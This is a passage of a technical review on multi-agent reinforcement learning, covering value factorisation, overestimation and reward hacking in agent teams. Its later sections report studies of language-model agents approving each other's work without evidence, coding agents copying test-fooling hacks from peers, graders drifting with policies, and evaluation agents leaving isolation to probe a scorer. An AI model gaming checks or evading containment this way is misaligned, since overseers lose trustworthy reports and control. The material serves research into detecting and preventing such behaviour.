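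In the experiments, the full system found plans for 70.8 per cent of tasks, and 6.4 per cent of the solved descriptions were unfaithful to the original task. After training on the solver's result alone, the figures were 39.8 and 35.7 per cent. The three roles together therefore seem to help, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing parameters. A comparison with three separate models could have done so, but Zhang and colleagues report results for these models in only one domain, where they solved no tasks and so left no solved descriptions to check for hacking.

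## Joint-action values and exploits that need coordination

Difference rewards give no guidance when two agents have to change their behaviour together. A team can instead learn the value of its agents' joint actions.

The joint-action value Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ) is the expected discounted future team reward if the agents take actions a₁ to aₙ in state s and follow the best joint policy afterwards. If each agent has k actions, there are kⁿ joint actions. With six actions each, three agents have 216 joint actions and ten agents have about 60 million. A learner that stored a separate value for each joint action would try most of them rarely or never.

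Many methods therefore build the joint-action value out of one value per agent, Qᵢ(τᵢ, aᵢ), where τᵢ is again the agent's history. A central program trains these values with access to the whole state, and afterwards each agent uses only its own. This works if the agents' own best actions together form the best joint action:

argmax Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = (argmax Q₁(τ₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(τₙ, aₙ)).

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019) call this condition individual-global-max (IGM) in *QTRAN*. IGM also reduces the computation needed for training, because ten agents can find the best of their 60 million joint actions by comparing 60 numbers.

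In some tasks, no set of individual values satisfies IGM. Suppose two agents have to press the button that matches a coloured light, and only the first agent can see the light. The best joint action depends on the colour, but the second agent's values cannot depend on it, so the agents would have to communicate.

### Sums and monotonic mixes

Value-decomposition networks (VDN), the factorisation method of Sunehag and colleagues, add the individual values up:

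Q = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ.

A sum always satisfies IGM, but it can represent a task exactly only if the effect of changing one agent's action is the same whatever the others do. For example, suppose two agents earn 1 if both push a heavy box and 0 otherwise. The second agent's push adds 1 if the first agent pushes and nothing if it doesn't, so no sum fits exactly. The closest one gives 0.75 when both push, 0.25 when one does and −0.25 when neither does. Both agents still learn to push despite these errors.

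QMIX replaces the sum with a function f that a neural network learns for each state:

Q = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ), with ∂f/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent.

The second condition, monotonicity, means that raising one agent's value never lowers the joint value. QMIX enforces this by using only non-negative weights in its mixing network. It can represent the heavy box exactly. However, *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that QMIX must rank each agent's actions in the same order whatever the other agents do. It can therefore represent an action whose value depends on what a teammate does, but not an action that changes from best to worst when the teammate acts differently. *QMIX* (2018), which introduced the method, noted that monotonicity is sufficient but not necessary for consistent choices.

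### The 3×3 game

Son and colleagues tested these limits on a game with one step and two agents, who each choose A, B or C.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent plays B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent plays C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

If all nine pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting sum gives each pair its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. The average is −5.33 for A's row and column, −4 for those of B and C, and −4.44 for the whole table. The best joint action, (A, A), therefore gets a fitted value of −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 = −6.22, the lowest of the nine, while (B, B) gets −4 − 4 + 4.44 = −3.56.

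Son and colleagues trained VDN and QMIX for 20,000 steps with completely random actions, so that both methods saw every pair many times.

| Pair | Actual reward | Best additive fit | Learned by VDN | Learned by QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 8 | −6.22 | −5.42 | −8.08 |
| One agent plays A | −12 | −4.89 | −4.70 to −3.87 | −8.08 |
| Neither plays A | 0 | −3.56 | −3.63 to −3.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |

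Neither method learned to play A. VDN could not have done so with this data, because the best additive fit ranks A last. QMIX gave the same value to all five pairs that contain A, and their average reward, (8 − 48)/5 = −8, explains that value.

The monotonicity constraint, to which Son and colleagues attribute QMIX's failure, is only part of the explanation. A monotonic function could also give 8 to (A, A) and −6 to every other pair. The squared errors of that fit total 288, compared with 320 for the fit with −8 and 0. The constraint rules out an exact fit, but training also converged to the slightly worse of two inexact ones. If the agents seldom play A, the data contain very few cases of (A, A), and the fit with −8 and 0 matches the data much better than the other.

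### Relative overgeneralisation

Agents that learn independently, each treating its teammates as part of the environment, avoid A for a similar reason. If the partner plays A with probability p, playing A earns 8p − 12(1 − p) = 20p − 12 on average, and playing B or C earns −12p. A is better only if 32p > 12, or p > 0.375. A partner that acts at random plays A with probability 1/3, slightly below this threshold.

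Relative overgeneralisation occurs when an agent judges an action by its average result over everything its teammates might do. The agent then prefers an action that is tolerable whatever they do (B) to one that is excellent only when they choose the matching action (A). The problem gets worse during training. If both agents now prefer B but still pick one of the three actions at random a tenth of the time, each plays A once in 30 steps, and both play it together about once in 900. A then earns −11.3 on average and B earns −0.4, a gap of 10.9, compared with 1.3 when partners acted at random.

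*Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same effect in factorised methods. These methods train on recorded experience, in which each joint action appears about as often as the agents choose it. Their learned values therefore fit common joint actions well and rare ones badly, and they undervalue an agent's part in a rare but excellent joint action.

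### Wider classes of joint value

VDN uses a single sum of individual values both to estimate the joint-action value and to choose actions. Son and colleagues' QTRAN separates these two uses. One network learns the joint-action value without constraints, and the individual values only have to add up to that value at the best joint action and to at least that value everywhere else. In the 3×3 game, the two agents' individual values for A were 3.84 and 4.16, which add up to the correct 8. For (A, B) the individual values added up to 6.13 although the reward is −12, but the agents still choose (A, A) because 6.13 is less than 8.

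Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, object that QTRAN enforces these conditions only through penalties during training, so IGM may not hold exactly. Their own method builds it into the formula:

Q = Σ Vᵢ + Σ λᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) Aᵢ.

Here Vᵢ is agent i's highest value, and Aᵢ is the value of its chosen action minus Vᵢ, so Aᵢ is zero for its best action and negative for any other. The weights λᵢ are positive and can depend on the whole joint action. In the 3×3 game, let the two Vᵢ add up to 8, and let Aᵢ be 0 for A and −1 for B and C. With a weight of 20 when only one agent chooses A, the value is 8 − 20 = −12. With weights of 4 when neither does, the value is 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. All nine values are then correct. Wang and colleagues prove that their formula can represent every joint value that satisfies IGM. QPLEX also learned the best policy in a harder version of the game, where (B, B) and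 (C, C) give a reward of 6 and agents are therefore more likely to settle on them.

*Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) instead learns values for the joint actions of each connected pair of agents. With only two agents, this gives a value for every joint action. However, the agents can no longer choose their actions independently and have to exchange messages to find the best joint action.

More recent papers disagree about why monotonic methods fail. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) reports that QMIX without its constraint reliably finds the best joint action in matrix games, even with simple random exploration, which some earlier researchers had blamed for the failures. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested larger games with three agents and five actions each, where only five of the 125 joint actions have a positive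 reward. Monotonic methods ended near the smallest of the five rewards. QTRAN and Weighted QMIX, which gives better joint actions more weight in the fit, reached a moderate one, and the paper's own method reached the largest. Being able to represent the best joint action therefore did not ensure that a method found it in training.

### A thought experiment: an exploit for two

In the 3×3 game the reward is correct, so missing (A, A) is purely a loss. The following thought experiment keeps that game's payoffs as the proxy reward but changes the true reward.

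Suppose two agents each report on a faulty machine. Each agent can report that it works without inspecting it (A) or inspect it in one of two ways (B or C). If the reports disagree, the team loses 12. If both agents choose A, the reports agree and the team finishes early, so the proxy reward is 8, but the fault goes unnoticed and the true reward is −20. The two rewards are equal for the other eight pairs of actions.

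| Learner | Learned behaviour | Proxy reward | True reward if (A, A) is an exploit | True reward if (A, A) is intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | Both avoid A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A learner with all nine values correct | Both play A | 8 | −20 | 8 |

VDN misses the exploit because it cannot represent the value of acting together. The better coordinator finds it and loses 20. If the designer wants (A, A), as in the last column, the same limitation leaves the team 8 worse off. Better coordination therefore lets a team reach more behaviours, both intended ones and exploits.

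The designer would have little warning of the exploit. If each agent skips inspecting the machine one time in 30, independently of the other, the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.95. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the proxy is then very good for ordinary behaviour.

The protection in the first row is also accidental, since it depends on the size of the penalty for a failed attempt. If the penalty for disagreement were 1 instead of 12, playing A with a random partner would earn 2 on average, while playing B would earn −1/3. VDN would then learn to play A and find the exploit. A limited learner misses only joint exploits that are heavily penalised when one agent attempts them alone. It finds exploits that need no partner as easily as any other learner.

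An unrestricted learner can also miss a joint exploit. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested a larger game in which one action gives a high reward only if every agent chooses it. The network that learned each joint value separately had too many to learn correctly in the available time.

### The cost of a limited learner

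The loss in the table's last column also occurs in larger tasks. Son and colleagues trained teams of two or four predators to catch prey on a grid. A team earned 1 if at least two predators caught a prey together and was penalised if only one did. With a penalty of 0.5, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN all learned to hunt. With four predators and a penalty of 1 or 1.5, the VDN and QMIX teams learned to run away from the prey. In the hardest setting, one version of QTRAN also failed to earn a positive reward, while the other was still improving when training ended after ten million steps.

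The predators ran away because the learning algorithm failed to teach them to hunt together, which would have earned more of the reward they were trained on. Running away looks like reward hacking because the predators avoid a penalty by not hunting.

No published experiment appears to compare factorised, independent and joint learners under a flawed team reward. Sunehag and colleagues compared all three, but their games used the true team reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found more reward hacking in more capable agents, but they varied network size and similar properties of a single policy, not the ability to coordinate.

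The predator task would be convenient for the missing experiment. A researcher could add a second kind of prey that the team reward counts but the designer wants spared, and vary the penalty for a predator that catches it alone. If the thought experiment is a good guide, all the learners would hunt the protected prey when the penalty is small, but only the better coordinators would when it is large. The result could differ if the better coordinators also learned more slowly, so the researcher should compare true reward both at equal proxy reward and at the end of training.

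### Overestimated joint values

Learners of joint values can also make the opposite error and expect too much from a joint action. The methods above train Q towards a target,

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a₁′, …, aₙ′),

where r is the team reward just received and the second term is the highest estimated value in the next state s′. If the estimates contain random errors, the highest is likely to be one with a positive error, so the target is too high on average.

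Overestimation gets worse as the number of joint actions grows. *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Pan, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which every estimate is a random number between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. With n agents and K actions each, there are Kⁿ joint actions, and the highest estimate averages Kⁿ/(Kⁿ + 1).

| Agents, with three actions each | Joint actions | Average of the highest estimate |
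|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.996 |

In this example the bias cannot exceed 0.5. With normally distributed errors the bias has no fixed limit, and *QSIM* (2026) proves an upper bound that grows with the square root of the number of agents. The theorem assumes that every joint action has an independent error, which is not true of factorised values. With VDN, the highest joint value is the sum of the agents' highest individual values, so their biases add up. Nine agents with equally noisy estimates would overestimate nine times as much as one.

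Pan, Rashid and colleagues studied a task in which three slow predators must surround a faster prey. QMIX's value estimates grew without limit, and the team's performance collapsed. Both the agents' individual values and the mixing network's weights kept rising, so the network amplified errors that were already growing. The next training targets then included these higher estimates.

Standard remedies for a single learner did not solve this overestimation. One is to keep two estimates and use the lower. Applying this to the individual values slowed their growth, but the slopes of the mixing network kept rising. When Pan, Rashid and colleagues penalised steep slopes instead, the individual values grew. Combining the two remedies also failed.

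Their own method adds a penalty λ(Q − R)² to the training loss, where R is the discounted return that the team actually collected from that point on. It also replaces the maximum with a softmax, a weighted average that gives higher values more weight. Averaging over all joint actions would be slow and would include many that the team has hardly tried, so the method averages only over the best joint action and those that differ from it in one agent's action. For ten agents with six actions each, that leaves 51 of about 60 million joint actions.

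Together, the two parts are equivalent to training towards the target

(r + γ × softmax average + λR)/(1 + λ).

Suppose the first two terms add up to 30, but the team collected only 12. With λ = 0.5, the target falls to (30 + 6)/1.5 = 24. A very small λ did not prevent the collapse, and a large one slowed learning. This may be partly because R comes from earlier play, including exploratory actions, and so underestimates what a better policy could earn.

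The method removed most of the bias. It beat QMIX and six other algorithms in three of four simulated tasks and matched the best of them in the fourth. It also beat QMIX in all four StarCraft battles that Pan, Rashid and colleagues tested. Training took 5.2 hours, compared with 4.8 for QMIX. A version that averaged over every joint action took 10.7 hours and performed worse.

VDN, QTRAN and QPLEX also overestimated heavily in the predator task, so a wider class of joint values does not prevent the problem. Later papers look for remedies. *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (2025) argues that earlier work considered only the maximum in the target and missed the overestimation that builds up as the network is optimised. *QSIM* weights actions by their similarity, using an action representation learned from experience.

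### Estimation errors and wrong rewards

A team that behaves badly may have a wrong reward or wrong estimates of a correct one. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) shows how alike the two can look, using a single agent in a grid task where a designer changes the reward for falling into a pit. Falling in is the best policy only if that reward is above 7.774. With a reward of 20, the agent learned to head for the nearest pit in all ten runs, which is a case of misspecification. With a reward of 5, an undertrained agent also headed for the pit, although a better policy was available, and the researchers at first mistook this for reward hacking.

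They could tell the cases apart because the grid is small enough to compute the best policy. That is usually impossible for a large team, but a designer can still compare the return the learner predicts with the return the team collects.

| Problem | Predicted return | Proxy return collected | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | Too high | Low | Low |
| Relative overgeneralisation | Too low for the best joint action | Low | Low |
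| Reward hacking | Can be accurate | High | Low |

In the first two rows of the table, the proxy is assumed to be correct. In practice, the problems can occur together, and fixing one can expose another. For example, if overestimation has kept a team from learning anything useful, a method that stabilises training may let the team find an exploit it had not reached.

The two kinds of error also combine when the reward itself is learned, for example from human preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the error of a learned reward as the difference between the learned and true rewards for each state and action. A learner that chooses the joint action with the highest estimate selects for both errors. Suppose a joint action is truly worth 0, the reward model rates it at 1, and the value network overestimates that rating by another 1. The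 team expects 2 and tries the action. The reward model gives it 1, so the estimate falls from 2 to 1 and stays there, because experience corrects only the value network's error.

The penalty used by Pan, Rashid and colleagues has the same limitation, because R is the sum of the rewards the team received. If a faulty reward model produced those rewards, the penalty keeps the estimates close to the faulty return.

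A reward model is also more likely to overrate some joint action when the team is larger. Suppose the model badly overrates one joint action in 1,000, at random. A single agent with six actions has a 0.6 per cent chance of having an overrated action available in a given state. Three such agents have a 19 per cent chance of having an overrated joint action available, and ten would have about 60,000 available. Real reward models make related errors on similar inputs, so these figures show only the direction of the effect. Whether a team reaches the overrated joint actions depends on how well it explores and coordinates. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* proposes weaker updates where the reward is likely to be wrong. To apply this to a team, the designer would need to estimate the reward's uncertainty for joint actions, because each agent's action may look ordinary on its own.

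### Joint values in language-model teams

A language model can write far too many different messages for a learner to give each a value. *Agent Q-Mix* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by applying QMIX only to who communicates with whom. In each round, every agent chooses one of six actions: work alone, send its message to everyone, query one teammate, collect everyone's messages, pass its work to the next agent for checking, or debate with one partner. The language models are frozen, and a small network learns the values of these actions. After two or three rounds, another model combines the results into an answer.

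The team reward is

w₁ × accuracy − w₂ × min(tokens/10,000, 1).

With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, w₁ is 1.25 and w₂ is 0.10, so the largest possible token penalty cancels the reward from 8 percentage points of accuracy. The penalty stops growing once a run has used 10,000 tokens, so beyond that point a team could write without limit for a very small gain. Runs on one of the hardest sets of maths problems averaged about 7,100 tokens per problem, so the cap may seldom have mattered.

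Agent Q-Mix averaged 72.7 per cent on seven sets of coding, reasoning and maths problems, compared with 48.7 for a single model and 68.6 for AutoGen, the best of the other multi-agent systems. The agents mostly sent messages to everyone on hard maths problems and often worked alone on easy programming problems. Jiang and colleagues also replaced one of the three agents with one that deliberately gave wrong answers. Accuracy on a reasoning test fell by only 2.9 points, but the test had 70 questions, so the drop was two answers.

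Jiang and colleagues prove that their training converges to the best joint policy, assuming a monotonic mix can represent the true joint values. That assumption excludes games like the 3×3 one, in which the right choice for one agent depends on what another does. The proof also requires the agents to try every joint action repeatedly. Three agents with six actions each have 216 possible joint actions per round, but training lasted 50 episodes of at most three rounds, so the agents tried at most 150 joint actions. The good results must therefore come from generalisation across similar choices, which the proof does not cover.

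It is also unclear how much the joint value contributes. Jiang and colleagues varied the number of agents, training examples and rounds, and the weight on accuracy, but did not test independent learners or a plain sum. A simple rule, such as sharing everything on hard problems and nothing on easy ones, might achieve much of the gain.

*Learning Who Talks to Whom* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach with ACTS, which takes the agents' roles into account and learns which teammates each agent should contact. With GPT-OSS-120B, it averaged 75.0 per cent over nine sets of problems, compared with 71.8 per cent for Agent Q-Mix, and used about 15 per cent fewer tokens. Its joint value is a weighted sum of the agents' values. The weights depend on the state and the current pattern of communication, but not on the actions the agents are about to choose. In any one state, ACTS can therefore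 represent only joint values that are sums, a narrower range than QMIX can represent. Its higher average score suggests that this restriction did little harm on these problems.

Those limits would give little protection if the reward were flawed. Both systems train on answers that a program can compare with known solutions. Suppose a designer replaced that comparison with a judge model that gives higher scores when the agents agree. Each agent that sent its message to everyone would make agreement a little more likely, whatever the others did. Because the gains would be roughly additive and no agent would lose by trying this alone, even VDN could learn the exploit.

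## Agents that check or imitate one another

When agents work together, one can learn partly from another's behaviour. One agent's review may decide whether another's work counts as finished, and one agent's code may serve as an example for another. An agent may also influence the person whose feedback determines another agent's reward.

### Approving work without evidence

In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied two language-model agents that check each other's work over ten episodes of a game designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang. In each episode, each agent solves its own task, such as analysing code or searching data. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. A rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received the complete log of the other's tool calls. Most logs are 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but an agent can send only about 1,000,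 so the rule permits only rejection.

After each episode, the agents receive 10 points for every verdict that matches whether the work was correct. About 87 per cent of the work is correct, so accepting work without the log earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earns 1.3. An agent that follows the rule and rejects such work is usually scored as wrong.

The models receive no training during the game, but each agent writes a private note after every episode and keeps it for later ones. In data from the original study, 98 of 100 agents based on Qwen3.6 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without the log. Agents that had been rejecting such work accepted it in the next episode 63.8 per cent of the time after a note relaxing the rule, compared with 11.4 per cent after other notes.

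Across ten models, agents started accepting each other's work without seeing the log in 93.6 per cent of runs. On Luo and colleagues' ten test sequences of tasks, both agents did this in 14 per cent of episodes with Gemma 4 31B, the lowest share, and 85 per cent with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the highest. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks, but both its agents accepted work without seeing the log in 82 per cent of episodes.

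The agents do not need to agree with each other to behave this way, though Luo and colleagues call it collusion. Each verdict earns points independently of the other, so accepting is the better choice whatever the other agent does. In a later test, an untrained agent accepted without the log in 72.5 per cent of its verdicts when its partner was also untrained, and in 69.0 per cent when its partner had learned to reject.

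When a checker accepts everything, its approvals don't show which 13 per cent of the work is faulty, and anyone who relies on them will assume that somebody checked the work. Accepting everything would be the right policy if the designer wanted only a good guess about whether the work is sound.

### Rewarding evidence instead of results

An obvious remedy is a larger penalty for accepting faulty work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong rejection loses 1 and a wrong acceptance loses 1 + λ. If a share p of the work is correct, accepting without evidence still earns more than rejecting when

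p > (2 + λ)/(4 + λ).

The penalty λ has to increase as the agents become more reliable. It has to exceed about 11 when p = 0.87 and exceed 36 when p = 0.95.

PROVE, the training method, bases the reward on whether the evidence arrived, which a program checks by comparing the messages with the real log.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log received, work correct | 1 | −1 |
| Log received, work faulty | −1 | 1 |
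| No complete log received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is now better for every value of p. The method also assigns credit to each step separately. A private note gets the reward of the agent's next verdict, a message gets the average reward of both verdicts, and work on the agent's own task gets 1 or −1 depending on the answer. Training compares each step with the same step in other runs, so an unsupported acceptance loses credit even in a run that went well overall.

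Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 runs of six episodes each and tested it on ten new sequences of ten episodes. The agents still received the misleading feedback during play.

| Percentage of | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accepted without the log | 65.0 | 1.0 |
| Verdicts that accepted without the log | 72.5 | 5.5 |
| Own tasks solved | 87.0 | 86.5 |

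The improvement held when the researchers reworded the rule, halved or doubled the message length, or gave the trained agent an untrained partner. After four training updates, the full method solved 86.7 per cent of the tasks, compared with 80.8 per cent for a version that gave agents no credit for their own tasks.

The results are weaker where the agents can send the log. Trained agents accepted without the log in 33.0 per cent of verdicts, down from 47.5 per cent. The strict comparison inflates these figures because it does not recognise a log that arrives in a slightly different format. With a looser comparison, the rate fell from 35.0 to 21.0 per cent.

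Training also did less to help agents find faulty work when the log could be sent. Luo and colleagues report that, overall, agents rejected 25.0 per cent of faulty work before training and 70.4 per cent after it. Most of that rise comes from the games with short messages, where trained agents reject almost everything. In the games where the log could be sent, their figures imply that agents accepted 18 of 26 faulty answers before training and 15 of 28 after it.

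This may be because a reviewer can receive a log without reading it. A reviewer that accepts everything accompanied by a log earns 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74 on average, so careful reading can add at most 0.26. The method also needs a rule whose evidence a program can check, such as "approve code only after the tests pass". Luo and colleagues tested it in only one environment.

### When the grader changes too

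When no program can check the evidence, developers often use a language model as the grader. A grader from the same model family as the policy may share its blind spots. If both keep training, they may also change in the same direction. For example, a developer might regularly replace the grader with a copy of the latest policy. If the policy has learned to write confident but empty answers, the new grader may rate them more highly than the old one did.

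In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on programming problems with a test program it could fool, and told it not to do so. Afterwards, the model still identified the tricks as reward hacks in multiple-choice questions. But when asked about using a trick itself, it more often described the trick as a way to prevent reward hacking. If the model had graded its own work, training could have changed the grades as well as the work.

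In Park's experiment, the grader came from the same family as the agents, but its weights stayed fixed, so the experiment did not test drift between two models. To detect drift, a developer can keep the original grader and some answers from before training, as in this invented example.

| Average score from | Old answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original grader | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Current grader | 0.68 | 0.85 |

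Suppose an independent check finds that 60 per cent of the answers are correct in both sets. The original grader's scores rise from 0.62 to 0.70, which suggests that the policy has learned to exploit it. The current grader scores the new answers at 0.85, so a developer who always used the latest grader would see a rise from 0.62 to 0.85 and might mistake it for progress. The independent check is essential because comparing the two graders cannot reveal errors that both make.

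### Copying a hack from a colleague

In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues tested whether a reward hack can spread to agents that were never trained to use it. They trained two source agents from the open models Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, first on synthetic documents that mentioned weaknesses in test programs, then by reinforcement learning on hard programming problems using a test program with those weaknesses. A submission counted as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter version of them.

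Fourteen other models then received three, five or ten of a source's programs before solving different problems. The prompt described these as team solutions that had passed the tests. In a separate experiment, a source and a target worked side by side for 12 rounds, and the target could consult a shared memory of both agents' earlier programs and test results. The table gives the percentage of the targets' programs that were hacks. The first two columns show the results with ten example programs.

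| Target | Qwen's code | Gemma's code | Memory shared with Qwen | Memory shared with Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 18.6 | 28.7 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 14.7 | 14.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 15.6 | 16.0 | 19.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 12.1 | 11.1 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Small open models could therefore pass a hack to much stronger ones. Qwen's hack spread more easily than Gemma's, probably because it looked like ordinary test infrastructure, whereas Gemma's usually replaced the whole solution. Source models that received only the documents or only the reinforcement learning passed on almost nothing.

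A model with a low rate in the table can still hack often under other conditions. When GPT-5.5's first program failed and it could revise the program using the error messages, it adopted Qwen's hack in 24.9 per cent of cases. Llama-3.3-70B almost never copied code, but it produced hacks for 40.9 per cent of problems when the Qwen source wrote its plans and revised them after each failure. With an ordinary planner instead of Qwen, no target model produced hacks for more than 1 per cent of problems.

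The targets' weights did not change in these experiments, so the hacks spread by imitation, not training. If a developer then trained the targets with the same weak tests, the reward would reinforce the hacks they had copied.

Hu and colleagues also passed programs along a chain of agents, each of which received only the previous agent's accepted programs. Suppose a small share x of those programs are hacks and the next agent sees k of them. The chance that it sees one hack is about kx. If θ is the probability that it then produces a hack itself, and u is the probability that it writes an accepted program without having seen any hacks, the next share is about

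(kθ/u) × x.

Hacks that start out rare therefore spread if kθ/u is above 1. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, kθ/u is 0.63 on easy problems where u = 0.8, and 2.5 on hard ones where u = 0.2. Hacks spread more easily on hard problems because fewer honest programs dilute them.

Hu and colleagues estimated a factor of 3.4 (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 6.3) for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems when the hacked programs contained comments justifying the hack. Without such comments, the factor was below 1. The justifications became more common and more persuasive along the chain. They also added correct programs to the pool from which they drew the examples. Hacks became rarer along the chain when correct programs made up about half of the pool, and had died out by the third step when correct programs made up about 69 per cent.

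### What code review prevents

Hu and colleagues found that asking the coder to check its own program before submitting it reduced hacking in every model tested, but most models still produced some hacks. Separate reviewers blocked most hacks, and several let through none or almost none. Most reviewers did worse when told in the prompt that the program had passed the automatic tests. The strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

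Rejecting an honest program wastes that work and also removes an honest example from the chain. A reviewer multiplies the factor above by the acceptance rate for hacks divided by the acceptance rate for other programs. If the reviewer accepts 20 per cent of hacks and 90 per cent of other programs, a factor of 3.4 falls to 0.76 and the hacks die out. If it still accepts 20 per cent of hacks but only 50 per cent of other programs, the factor is 1.36 and the hacks spread.

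Several orchestrators assigned more problems to a hacking agent than to the same model without the hacking, because they judged agents partly by their test results. In another experiment, models combined four agents' programs into a final answer. When the hacking agent was a Gemma model and only its program had passed the tests, Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a hack in 42.7 per cent of cases. When an honest agent's program had also passed, every model delivered hacks in less than 1 per cent of cases.

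### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. According to METR, their main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Luo and colleagues describe METR's finding as an attempt to make the scorer pass unsolvable tasks. They also note that OpenAI lists reward hacking, unauthorised communication and the adoption of other agents' goals among the causes. The incident cannot show how training produced this behaviour, because there was no comparison group with different training and agents trained separately might act the same way once they can communicate.

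### Changing what another agent is rewarded for

In *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) consider assistants that learn their rewards from people. One assistant can change another's behaviour by manipulating the person the other learns from.

In one example, two people each have an assistant that makes vaccines. A person values each vaccine of type 1 at θ and each of type 2 at 1 − θ, but the assistants do not know θ. Both people say which type they prefer, and the assistants make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. The first assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines, and the second person's best response is to give in by withholding a truthful answer, so the second assistant has nothing to learn its reward from.

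Ward and colleagues propose giving the assistants a shared value prior, which is a built-in assumption that people want similar things. In this example, the assumption is that the two people's values of θ differ by less than 1/18. Making 90 vaccines of type 1 is worth 90θ and making 50 of each type is worth 50, so the first plan is better only if θ is above 5/9. Suppose the first person prefers type 1 and the second prefers type 2. The second person's θ is then below 1/2, so the first person's must be below 1/2 + 1/18 = 5/9. Making 50 of each is therefore better for the first person too. The first assistant can learn this only if the second person answers truthfully, so it has a reason not to interfere.

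In a blog post with the same title, Ward (2022) also proves that manipulation can make feedback worthless. If a manipulator can impose any behaviour on a person, and chooses it regardless of what the person wants, that behaviour contains no information about the person's preferences. Ward adds that the problem arises even when an observer is only unsure whether manipulation occurred, but behaviour can still be informative in that case. For example, if nine people in ten answer freely, the answers are still good evidence of what people want.

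The researcher Rohin Shah objected in a comment that the shared value prior is a temporary solution at best. Once an assistant has learned the preferences of the person it assists, it gains nothing from other people's honest answers and can start manipulating those people. Ward accepted the point and was not sure about endorsing the assumption of a shared prior, which may also be false. Keeping the assistant uncertain for longer, for instance because people's preferences change, might extend the protection.

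*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) sorts the ways agents can undermine one another's optimisation into five classes.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate | Two pricing programs raised the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars |
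| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals get in each other's way | Scientists spend effort competing for grants instead of doing research |
| Adversarial optimisation | One agent exploits the gaps in another's model of the world | A trader makes trades that mislead others into buying or selling |
| Input spoofing and filtering | One agent invents or hides evidence that another learns from | False reviews distort a rating system |
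| Goal co-option | One agent controls a system that another relies on and changes its reward, data or output | An attacker alters some of the labels in a training set |

The threat in the vaccine game is closest to input filtering, because it hides a truthful answer from the assistant that needs it. Mutual approval does not fit any class well, because Manheim defines these failures by the harm an agent suffers from others' actions, and agents that approve each other's work both earn more reward. Manheim also notes that the examples mostly involve two parties and leave out groups that coordinate to manipulate a system.

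### Groups of aligned agents

A group can also behave worse than its members do alone. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compares single agents with organisations of ethically aligned agents on consultancy and software tasks. On average, the organisations achieved more of the business goals but scored lower on ethics. In one task, their solutions attracted more views than single agents' solutions and recommended a larger share of articles containing misinformation. In another, on sepsis in intensive care, single agents tended to give more priority to not missing cases than the organisations did.

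Single agents refused unethical tasks more often, but this does not explain the whole difference, because the work they did produce was also less harmful. Human raters, too, judged the organisations' proposals less ethical.

One possible explanation is that a group considers more options than a single agent does. Suppose every draft of a proposal, whoever writes it, has a 20 per cent chance of containing a profitable but unethical step. A group that writes five drafts and keeps the most profitable one will include such a step 67 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent that writes one draft. Members could object to the chosen draft, but they may not. Avalon-M1's agents, for example, kept refusing to take part in harm but reported it less often as training went on.

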